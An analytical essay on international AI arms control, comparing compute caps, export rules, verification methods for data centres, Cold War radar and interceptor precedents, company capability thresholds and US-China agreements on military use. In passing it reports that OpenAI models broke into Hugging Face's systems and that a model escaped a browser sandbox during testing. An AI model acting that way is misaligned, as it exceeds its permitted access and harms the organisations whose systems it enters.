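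A threshold that triggers duties doesn't need to be as accurate as a cap. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas a cap would have stopped the developer from building the model. The EU and state laws therefore show that legislators can define training compute, but not that rival governments would accept a limit based on it.

American export rules have come closer to setting a maximum. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published a rule that gave countries allocations of "total processing performance" (TPP). An H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so its TPP is 989 times 16, or 15,824. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, most countries outside the groups of close allies and embargoed states could expect approval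 for up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. Beyond that, the bureau would presume that a licence should be refused.

Dividing 790 million by 15,824 gives just under 50,000 H100s, which agrees with the cap of 50,000 chips per country reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. Agreements between governments could double the cap. The Commerce Department announced on 12 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, so the caps were barely tested.

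The Bureau of Industry and Security then adopted a different kind of quantity limit for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, allows case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

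This ceiling rises with American sales. If a company had shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could seek licences for up to 100,000 for China. An H200 computes at about the same speed as an H100, so 100,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The rule is designed to keep China's supply below America's and does not set a fixed limit on what China can train.

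Both export rules are also unilateral. They restrict what American exporters may sell, while a treaty would have to cover chips a country already owns or makes itself.

### What each count leaves out

The number of chips is the simplest quantity to check, but it doesn't show what the chips are doing. Capping it limits how fast a country can compute without limiting the size of any one training run. A country with 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days, or perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in a year. A cap on all chips would also restrict inference as well as training. Negotiators would have to convert different chips to a common unit, as the draft treaty does with H100-equivalents. That unit measures arithmetic speed but not memory, so the draft adds a separate memory limit for groups of chips.

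Cluster size, meaning the number of chips linked together, is a better guide to whether a site could carry out a large run. But it does not show whether the site has done so, and a country could have any number of clusters below the limit.

Electricity use is easier to observe from outside. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by Nvidia's specification, so 29,000 of them would use about 20 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. Satellites and utility records might reveal that much demand. But newer chips do more computation per watt, and an electricity bill does not show whether a data centre was training a model or running one for customers.

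The number of operations in a training run is the measure most closely tied to a particular model, but also the hardest to observe. Even a count that included later refinement would miss the computation used for inference and, if the model was distilled from another, the computation used for that other model. Better training methods also let developers get the same abilities from less computation, so a given count does not correspond to a fixed level of ability. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into such methods. Supervising that research would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

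Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors can prove a run used fewer than a given number of operations, someone else has to show that staying below that number makes people safer.

### How inspectors would check the numbers

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' work into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that an operator's declared uses are real and permitted, and that nobody is using a large amount of computing power without declaring it.

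The search for undeclared chips could begin with the factories. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the main chip producers hand over detailed records of production and sales. Inspectors would compare these with the chips that each side declared, then look for discrepancies in satellite images and electricity use. The calculation resembles the material balance in nuclear safeguards:

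chips unaccounted for = chips made + imports − exports − certified destruction − chips in the register

Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so the result should be zero. But the calculation has to include chips sold before the agreement, for which records may be poor. It also has to be very accurate. If a country had two million H100s and the register omitted 0.5 per cent of them, the 10,000 missing chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

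Inspectors at a declared data centre would then ask what the chips had done. An operator could save copies of a model at intervals during training. A separate computer that both sides trusted would start from one copy, repeat a short stretch of the training with the declared code and data, and check that the result matched the next copy. Inspectors could choose the stretches at random, so they would not have to repeat the whole run.

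Inspectors would also have to check that the declared jobs accounted for everything the data centre did. Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signals, from which analysts would estimate total computation. A centre with 10,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be a tenth of that, so inspectors would need an estimate accurate to within a few per cent to notice that such a run was undeclared.

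Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle provide evidence of compliance even if the others failed. The table shows how ready they judge each layer to be.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs, for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common, but not secure enough to rely on against a state |
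| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Research |
| Physical sensors | Estimate total computation and check it against declared jobs | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Usable with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Usable with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Search for hidden sites and false declarations | Already in use |

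The three technical layers would be designed to protect commercial and military secrets. Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which protects data while the chip processes it and can produce a signed statement of which software was running. A more ambitious approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, an operator might prove that a run stayed below a threshold while keeping the model and data hidden. No one has yet shown that such methods would work across a whole agreement when a government is trying to defeat them.

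Both governments would also have to trust the checking equipment. If one side supplied it, the other might suspect that it was being used to spy. *If you can't trust then verify* describes the "Glass Perimeter", a proposal by a researcher named Cankaya that would avoid the need for jointly trusted chips. It relies on physical inspection and on optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable into two copies of the same signal.

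The layers that are ready now all depend on people, so they are less independent of each other than they look. A government that could keep a project's staff from talking to inspectors could probably also keep them from becoming whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues accept that it is unclear how effective these methods are. Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. That fits thresholds of about 10^25 FLOP and above, but it gives much less support to the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, a level that a few hundred chips could reach in 100 days.

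Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors at the data centres and add better technology as it became available. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure mechanisms inside chips. Until then, if inspectors could not establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power without learning anything about its past work, but the owner would lose the use of the chip.

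Governments have done little of the preparatory work. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The institute recommended that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

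### Whether checking reveals too much

Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, thinks better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. In an August 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, he tests this idea on an imagined agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Both countries could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

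Checking a declaration would require a lot of information. A monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The monitor would also learn from the answers how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. A series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an intelligence agency combined the reports with satellite images and hiring records. Governments would also have to worry about what future AI systems might extract from the stored data.

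Daley describes a loop in which a government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, so the other side becomes less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement at home use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis makes cheating easier to detect, but it also reveals more secrets from the same data.

Daley takes the political part of the loop from the negotiations over nuclear testing. A country could weaken the seismic signal of an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of a test ban stressed the worst case and said any remaining doubt was reason enough to reject a ban, while supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be. He expects similar disputes about the size of undeclared training run that monitors must be able to detect,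 and how quickly they must detect it.

His main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring channels would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the monitors had collected and kept. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. He also wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for two decades before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

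The loop is plausible, but Daley does not show how strong it would be. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem and still exchanged data from missile flight tests under START I. The strength of the loop also depends on what the treaty counts. Inspectors need to see chips and their serial numbers to check a cap on chips, but they need to know something about the work itself to check a limit on operations in a training run. The MIRI draft would require both, so it would expose more than a chip cap alone.

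AI Frontiers replies that governments do not have to wait for methods that protect secrets. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read their internal messages, code and records of computer use. Companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. The proposal accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that a determined rival government could already steal most of them through hacking, bribed employees or compromised equipment.

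This answer is reasonable for commercial secrets, although a company may still prefer the risk of theft to certain disclosure. It is weaker for military secrets. AI Frontiers discusses access to AI companies and their data centres, but Daley also worries about sites that support intelligence agencies and armed forces. A government may accept foreign inspectors at a company that makes chatbots but still refuse them at a site that helps plan its wars.

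A chip register would add to this fear because it would list the locations of valuable targets. Scher and colleagues see gathering chips in declared facilities as an advantage partly because the chips would be easier to disable if a country persistently broke the agreement. AI Frontiers suggests that if inspections were refused, a country could respond with cyberattacks on training runs or sabotage of key suppliers. A government that read these proposals could easily share Iran's suspicion of inspectors.

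The MIRI draft tries to meet the military objection by allowing more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. This is probably the only arrangement that armed forces would consider. But researchers have not finished developing the automated methods, so checks at the sites that matter most to rivals would depend on the least reliable technology.

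## The view that limits should apply to what systems can do

A cap on computation would treat a large model that reads X-rays the same as one that breaks into computer networks if both took the same number of operations to train. It would also miss a small model that helps a cheap drone find a tank. Some researchers would therefore write rules for systems with dangerous abilities and leave other systems alone, however much computation went into them.

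In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticize American export controls for limiting chips rather than what AI systems can do. They point out that Ukraine's army uses models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on processors about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 chip. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is meant for training a model to spot radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. In their view, Washington regulated chips because chips are easy to count, and never settled what harm it was trying to prevent. When the Commerce Department withdrew its chip quotas, it cited burdens on industry and diplomacy, and it didn't have to show that dropping the quotas was safe because nobody had defined the danger.

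The drone and destroyer examples involve narrow systems, so they show that a compute limit would miss much military AI, but not that compute is a poor guide to the most capable general-purpose models.

### The radar limit in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Arms control has limited capabilities before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Much of the treaty consisted of numerical limits. Each side could have two defended sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The negotiators also limited the large radars that interceptors need to guide them, because these take years to build and a government planning a forbidden nationwide defence would have had to start with them.

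They did it with a formula. Under the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), neither side could deploy a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once, if its "potential" exceeded three million:

potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square metres

A radar that emits an average of 30,000 watts through a 100-square-metre antenna is exactly at the limit, as is one that emits 10,000 watts through 300 square metres. The product of power and antenna area, called the radar's potential, is sensible to limit because it largely determines how well a radar can search the sky. For a given object, patch of sky and search time, range grows with the fourth root of the potential, so a radar would need a potential of 48 million to see twice as far as one at the limit. The parties based the limit on a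 real system. They agreed to treat the smaller of the two large radars permitted at a defended missile field as having a potential of three million, and then held most other phased-array radars to the same figure.

This radar limit is probably the closest precedent for a capability limit on AI. It applied to a radar's strength, whatever the owner called the radar, and did not restrict weaker ones. It also rested on physical quantities that other countries could observe, since a satellite could photograph an antenna and a receiver outside the country could pick up the signal.

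The negotiators could not apply the limit to every radar, however, because both countries needed powerful ones for other purposes. They exempted radars at the permitted defence sites and test ranges, as well as those used for tracking objects in space or checking compliance with treaties. They also allowed new early-warning radars of any strength, provided these stood on the edge of the country and faced outwards, which would make them poorly suited to directing a defence of the interior.

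Some of these exceptions depended on location and others on purpose. In 1978 the two sides dealt with powerful radars used as measuring equipment in weapons tests. The American commissioner, Buchheim, recorded that any above three million could stand only at the agreed test ranges (*Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, 1978). Their location could be checked by satellite. The exception for space tracking did not restrict location.

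### The Krasnoyarsk dispute

In 1983 American intelligence found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space.

The real reasons for the site were practical, according to Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), which draws on a book by two former Soviet experts on the negotiations. The Soviet military wanted early warning of missiles from the north-east. A lawful site on the periphery, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction, so building inland was cheaper. The space-tracking story was "not entirely false", since a radar that can detect missiles can also detect satellites.

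The two governments could agree that the radar was far above three million and still disagree about whether it was legal. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records an informal Soviet suggestion that Moscow might remove everything except the space-tracking function, for instance with baffles that restricted the angle of the beam, and let American inspectors confirm the change. The change would have resembled the visible differences that SALT II required on some aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that in 1988 a Soviet official offered to dismantle the radar if Washington promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, while still insisting that the radar was built to track "space objects".

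The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that the American delegation called new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the Soviet Union tore down the radar. The delegation also threatened to declare a material breach, which would have given the United States legal grounds to abandon the treaty. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, privately told his American counterpart that it was an early-warning radar, put there for convenience and to save money. The next month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he publicly called it an "open violation". The Soviet Union began demolishing the radar in 1990.

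The limit achieved much of what it was meant to do. The United States noticed the radar before it was working, and neither country built a nationwide missile defence while the treaty was in force. But it took six years to settle a dispute about one very large building that was badly suited to missile defence anyway. Because the treaty made an exception based on purpose, the Soviet Union could give an explanation that satellite photographs could not disprove. The rule on location exposed that explanation as false, because it did not allow an early-warning radar in the middle of Siberia.

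An AI rule that exempted medical or defensive work would invite the same kind of claim. A model that finds software flaws for owners to fix can also find them for an attacker, and it has no location or direction for an inspector to check.

### Drawing a line by tested speed

The ABM Treaty also barred both sides from giving other defences, such as those against aircraft or short-range missiles, the ability to stop long-range missiles, and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define that phrase. In 1972 the United States said it would count a test as being in an ABM mode if, for example, an interceptor flew against a target with the trajectory of a long-range missile.

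The vagueness became a problem in the 1990s, after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991 and the United States wanted better defences against such shorter-range "theatre" missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains that the missiles classed as strategic in 1972 included a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres, so a defence built to stop it could count as an illegal defence against strategic missiles.

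Washington proposed that an interceptor should fall under the treaty only if tests had shown that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia objected that an interceptor might stop its missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. Russia wanted to limit the interceptor's own speed to 3 kilometres a second, which would have allowed the US Army's main new system, at about 2.8, but ruled out two naval designs expected to exceed 4.

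After almost four years of talks, the two sides signed a compromise in September 1997.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against targets faster than 5 km/s | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Tests against targets with a range above 3,500 km | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Basing in space | Always treated as faster | Banned |
| Who decides whether the system is legal | Nobody needs to: it is legal if it meets the test limits | Each government, for its own systems |

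They also agreed to announce tests in advance and exchange data each year, including the highest speed each interceptor had reached.

The compromise worked best for slow interceptors, which mattered less, because the parties had numerical limits that both could apply. For the fast interceptors that worried Russia, they agreed on which tests to prohibit but left each government to judge whether its own system complied. Some Russian observers claimed that both sides had to agree before the United States could deploy such a system, but the Clinton administration denied it. The agreements never entered into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

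Russia's objection would be harder to answer for AI. An air force cannot rely on an interceptor to hit a fast target if it has never tested it against one, but an AI model may have an ability that its developer never tested for, and a user may find it within days of release. A rule based on demonstrated capability would therefore require someone to look for such abilities, with tests good enough to find them.

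### Defining a weapon by its effects

Gupta and Reddie propose a general definition that could underlie such tests. They would treat an AI system as weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to do any of the following, or if it has an immediate capability to do so:

- cause physical, digital or psychological harm;
- create a decisive asymmetric advantage in a conflict;
- materially facilitate either of these effects.

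The definition does not rely on intent alone, because intent is difficult to prove and a regulator needs to act before the harm occurs. Under the capability half of the definition, a system that can design new pathogens is weaponised whatever its developer intended. To protect ordinary research, this half covers only systems that can cause the harm immediately or after trivial modification. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to recognise military targets would not qualify.

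The idea comes from the law of armed conflict, which requires states to review new weapons by their foreseeable effects and use as well as their physical form. Limits of this kind are not defined by computation. To apply the idea, Gupta and Reddie want continually updated tests of particular tasks that each specify the data, measure of success, conditions of use and hardware. A chemical weapons test would measure whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or find a workable way to make one, rather than whether it can describe a nerve agent. An existing set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, mostly measures knowledge, which they consider too weak a basis for regulation.

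They would keep compute thresholds but set them based on test results. If a test showed that mid-range chips were enough for some dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to revise its export limits. Their proposal therefore differs less from counting chips than its title suggests.

The definition is easier to apply to a target-recognition program than to a general-purpose model. Gupta and Reddie would exclude a large model used for benign purposes if it had no credible misuse, but almost any very capable model has one. A model that can find unknown software flaws would count as weaponised under their definition even while thousands of companies used it to repair their own systems. Their second effect is also broad, since they apply it to intelligence analysis and logistics. A government could use wording like this to decide which exports to license. In a treaty that banned weaponised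 AI, the same wording would probably either ban many commercial models or lead to a dispute over each one.

### How companies assign capability levels

Leading AI companies already have rules of this kind for their own models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, it defines two levels of capability based on the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of such harm, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development, and it commits to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards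 must be.

For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the basis for this finding. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and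 operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the underlying computer, and combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical because it judged that the results taken together matched the description, not because of any single score. Another assessor could reasonably ask how many systems count as "many", or how well protected a system must be. SALT II's negotiators faced the same kind of question about new missiles and answered it with a five per cent rule, but nobody has agreed an equivalent for hacking.

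Anthropic uses similar levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help in making novel ones that could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. Anthropic may have been right, but whether that much help amounts to CB-2 is a matter of judgement, and a rival government would want to decide for itself.

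The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach by letting the European Commission designate models below the Act's compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers test results, the size of the model and its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many people and businesses use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Several of these criteria measure inputs or popularity, so designation depends only partly on capability. The standard also changes over time, because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that meets the standard this year may no longer meet it in two years, even though it is no less dangerous.

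All of these are categories with consequences attached, not counts. The parties to New START could add up their warheads and compare the total with the limit of 1,550. Capability levels such as Critical can't be added up this way, and a company that runs a million copies of Astra still has one model at one level. A treaty could ban a category outright, as the INF Treaty banned a class of missile. It could also limit how many models in the category each country may have, but negotiators would then again have to decide what counts as a separate model.

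### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Companies write these thresholds, test their own models and decide what happens next. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI had paused some training of Astra for two weeks, and held back some larger runs for longer, after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Two days after classifying Astra as Critical, OpenAI released it with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities, because the company believed its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Under an arms control agreement, the equivalent would be a government finding that it had built a restricted missile and then certifying that its own precautions made deployment acceptable.

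Companies can change their rules just as the rules start to matter. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. Anthropic had already gone further. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

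The change is understandable, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But it also means that a threshold can stay the same while the consequence of crossing it disappears. A government relying on these thresholds for its security would have to track changes to those consequences as closely as the test results.

Supporters of capability limits reply that outsiders should judge what systems can do. Gupta and Reddie want evaluators to be independent of the companies they assess and to publish how they build their tests. They would put the testing under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and run it on isolated computers so that companies could submit models without exposing trade secrets. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of AI developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company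 to embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Outside auditors would answer part of the objection. They could check that a company ran the tests it described, that the results supported its finding and that the promised safeguards were in place. An embedded evaluator could do this during development, when a Critical model first becomes a concern, rather than at release. But an auditor who checks a company against its own policy cannot stop the company from rewriting that policy. Preventing that would require a law that fixes both the threshold and the consequences of crossing it. An auditor licensed in Illinois or a laboratory run by the US government would also not reassure the Chinese government. Evaluators checking limits between states would need access that both governments accepted, which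 would raise the same worries about secrets as inspections of data centres.

### A proposal for a number

OpenAI has since suggested a measure that looks more like the radar limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level, and the levels could rise as safety methods improved. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards and what governments would do.

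To set the levels, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / P^(1/N)

Here N is the number of pieces the model divides a text into, and P is the probability it gives the whole text. A model that gives each correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity.

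A perplexity figure is less reliable than one like three million watt-square-metres, partly because it depends on how a model divides text. Suppose two models give the same long text the same probability, 1 in 10^1000. If one divides the text into 1,000 pieces, its perplexity is 10. If the other divides it into 2,000, its perplexity is about 3.2, although it predicted the text no better. Negotiators could fix that with a counting rule, such as measuring per letter on an agreed text, but other problems would remain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

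Perplexity also measures general skill at predicting text, which makes a model better at medicine and law as well as hacking. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict the harmless systems that a capability rule is supposed to leave alone. It would not cover a small program that recognises destroyers, because that program does not predict text.

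## The view that states should restrict uses and exchange warnings

Governments have to measure AI before they can limit computation or capability. Some arms control specialists would avoid the need for measurement by letting countries build whatever models they like, forbidding a few dangerous military uses, and having governments warn each other when something goes wrong.

Governments have restricted the uses of general-purpose technologies before. Between 1868 and 1936, the European powers signed a series of agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, aerial bombing, submarines and warships. These agreements restricted which weapons armed forces could build with chemistry or the internal combustion engine, or how they could use those weapons in war. None was meant to stop the spread of either technology.

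This history is central to Lamberth and Scharre's argument in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They made much the same case in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, and compare it to an agreement among nineteenth-century governments not to industrialise. But they think states could forbid particular uses.

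### When arms control succeeds

Lamberth and Scharre argue that success depends on whether states want a restriction (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility).

On this view, the desirability of a restriction depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Most governments have renounced chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but the states that have them keep them because they are so valuable. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether other states can tell if they do, and how many countries have to agree.

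The ban on blinding lasers did well on nearly all of these criteria. In 1995 governments agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban has held so far, although CNAS admits that it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. Armies gave up little, because they can still use "dazzlers", which blind an enemy temporarily and have a similar effect in battle. The negotiators banned only weapons designed for this one purpose, without setting a maximum power for lasers or restricting other laser technology.

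Germany and Britain both entered the Second World War hoping to limit air attacks on each other's cities, but a navigation error was enough to end their restraint. At first they aimed only at military targets. In August 1940 German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then began the Blitz.

Lamberth and Scharre attribute Hitler's initial restraint to fear of retaliation, not respect for the law. Germany's earlier bombing of Warsaw and Rotterdam supports this explanation, because neither Poland nor the Netherlands could bomb Berlin in return. They also cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

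This framework is better at explaining old cases than at predicting new ones. Nobody has an independent measure of military value, so there is a risk of inferring from a successful ban that armies never much wanted the weapon. Most armies have given up chemical weapons even though these have some military value. CNAS points out that the mere threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim.

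AI looks unpromising by these criteria. Many armed forces think it will change warfare, so they are reluctant to give up uses they may later need. Because AI is widely available, many countries would have to join an agreement. The word "AI" is also vague enough for governments to dispute whether a ban covers a given system.

### What Lamberth and Scharre recommend

Because of these difficulties, they recommend looking for narrow uses that governments regard as unusually dangerous, such as some in nuclear forces, autonomous weapons or cyber operations. They do not propose a list, because governments do not yet know how armies will use AI, and earlier rules failed when negotiators guessed wrong about a new technology. Before the First World War, for example, maritime law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced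 submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship.

They first recommend more talks between governments and between academics, with engineers and technology companies taking part. They would also have the United States persuade other countries to adopt its published principles on military AI. They would then seek agreements, starting with those that hardly anyone opposes. Their main example is a set of rules for uncrewed ships, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other. They expect all this to be slow. The leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss arms control, with modest results.

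Lamberth and Scharre only partly agree with those who want no ceiling at all. They say the most important step is to shape the technology so that governments can control it later, mainly through chips. They want the United States to restrict China's production of advanced chips, keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, track where chips go, and require developers to report large training runs. China could easily see this as an attempt to hold it back, which would make it less likely to cooperate on restricting uses.

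### Restricting the weapon instead of its software

*The GPT Dilemma*, a July 2024 paper, identifies four points at which an observer may be unable to tell whether a general-purpose model is civilian or military.

- **Inputs.** Developers use the same kinds of chips, data and training methods for both.
- **Capabilities.** A model that can plan deliveries for a supermarket can also plan supplies for a brigade.
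- **Use cases.** Software that finds damaged crops in aerial photographs works much like software that finds vehicles.
- **Deployment.** An army may buy the same commercial service as a bank, so even the finished system may not look military.

The paper argues for avoiding this ambiguity by limiting specific weapon platforms, with the INF Treaty as a precedent. That treaty banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, so inspectors did not have to tell them apart. An AI agreement could similarly restrict a type of aircraft, vehicle or missile and leave its owner free to run any software on it.

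Lamberth and Scharre make a similar suggestion about small drones. If governments feared swarms of drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones. That would be easier to check than a ban on only "smart" ones, which may look identical to "dumb" ones. States could also limit features such as size, weight, range or payload, which outsiders can observe and owners cannot quickly change.

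This would avoid having to inspect a model's weights, but armies would have to give up weapons that nobody objects to in order to get rid of the ones people fear. They would also give up more under a small-drone ban than they would have in 2023. Russia and Ukraine now use such drones in enormous numbers, and few armies that have watched the war would agree to do without them. Lamberth and Scharre themselves say a weapon is sometimes easier to ban before armed forces rely on it.

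Limits on platforms also don't restrict AI that runs on ordinary computers, such as a general-purpose model used to break into computer networks or advise a military commander.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed on a principle about use and on a way to exchange warnings. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was an easy promise by Lamberth and Scharre's criteria, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. The statement also leaves out a good deal, such as the use of AI in warning systems. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from such a system would still have the control that the statement calls for.

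China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during economic consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. The American version used "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

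Neither Trump nor Xi proposed a limit. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions". That would go well beyond the 2024 statement, but what they agreed is unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems.

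Bessent's wording was also inconsistent. He spoke of "any" military decision, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he also said AI should not independently authorise "major" operations. Some warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew might react too slowly. A rule about every decision might forbid those guns, but a rule about major operations probably would not. Neither government has explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike, or how anyone would check.

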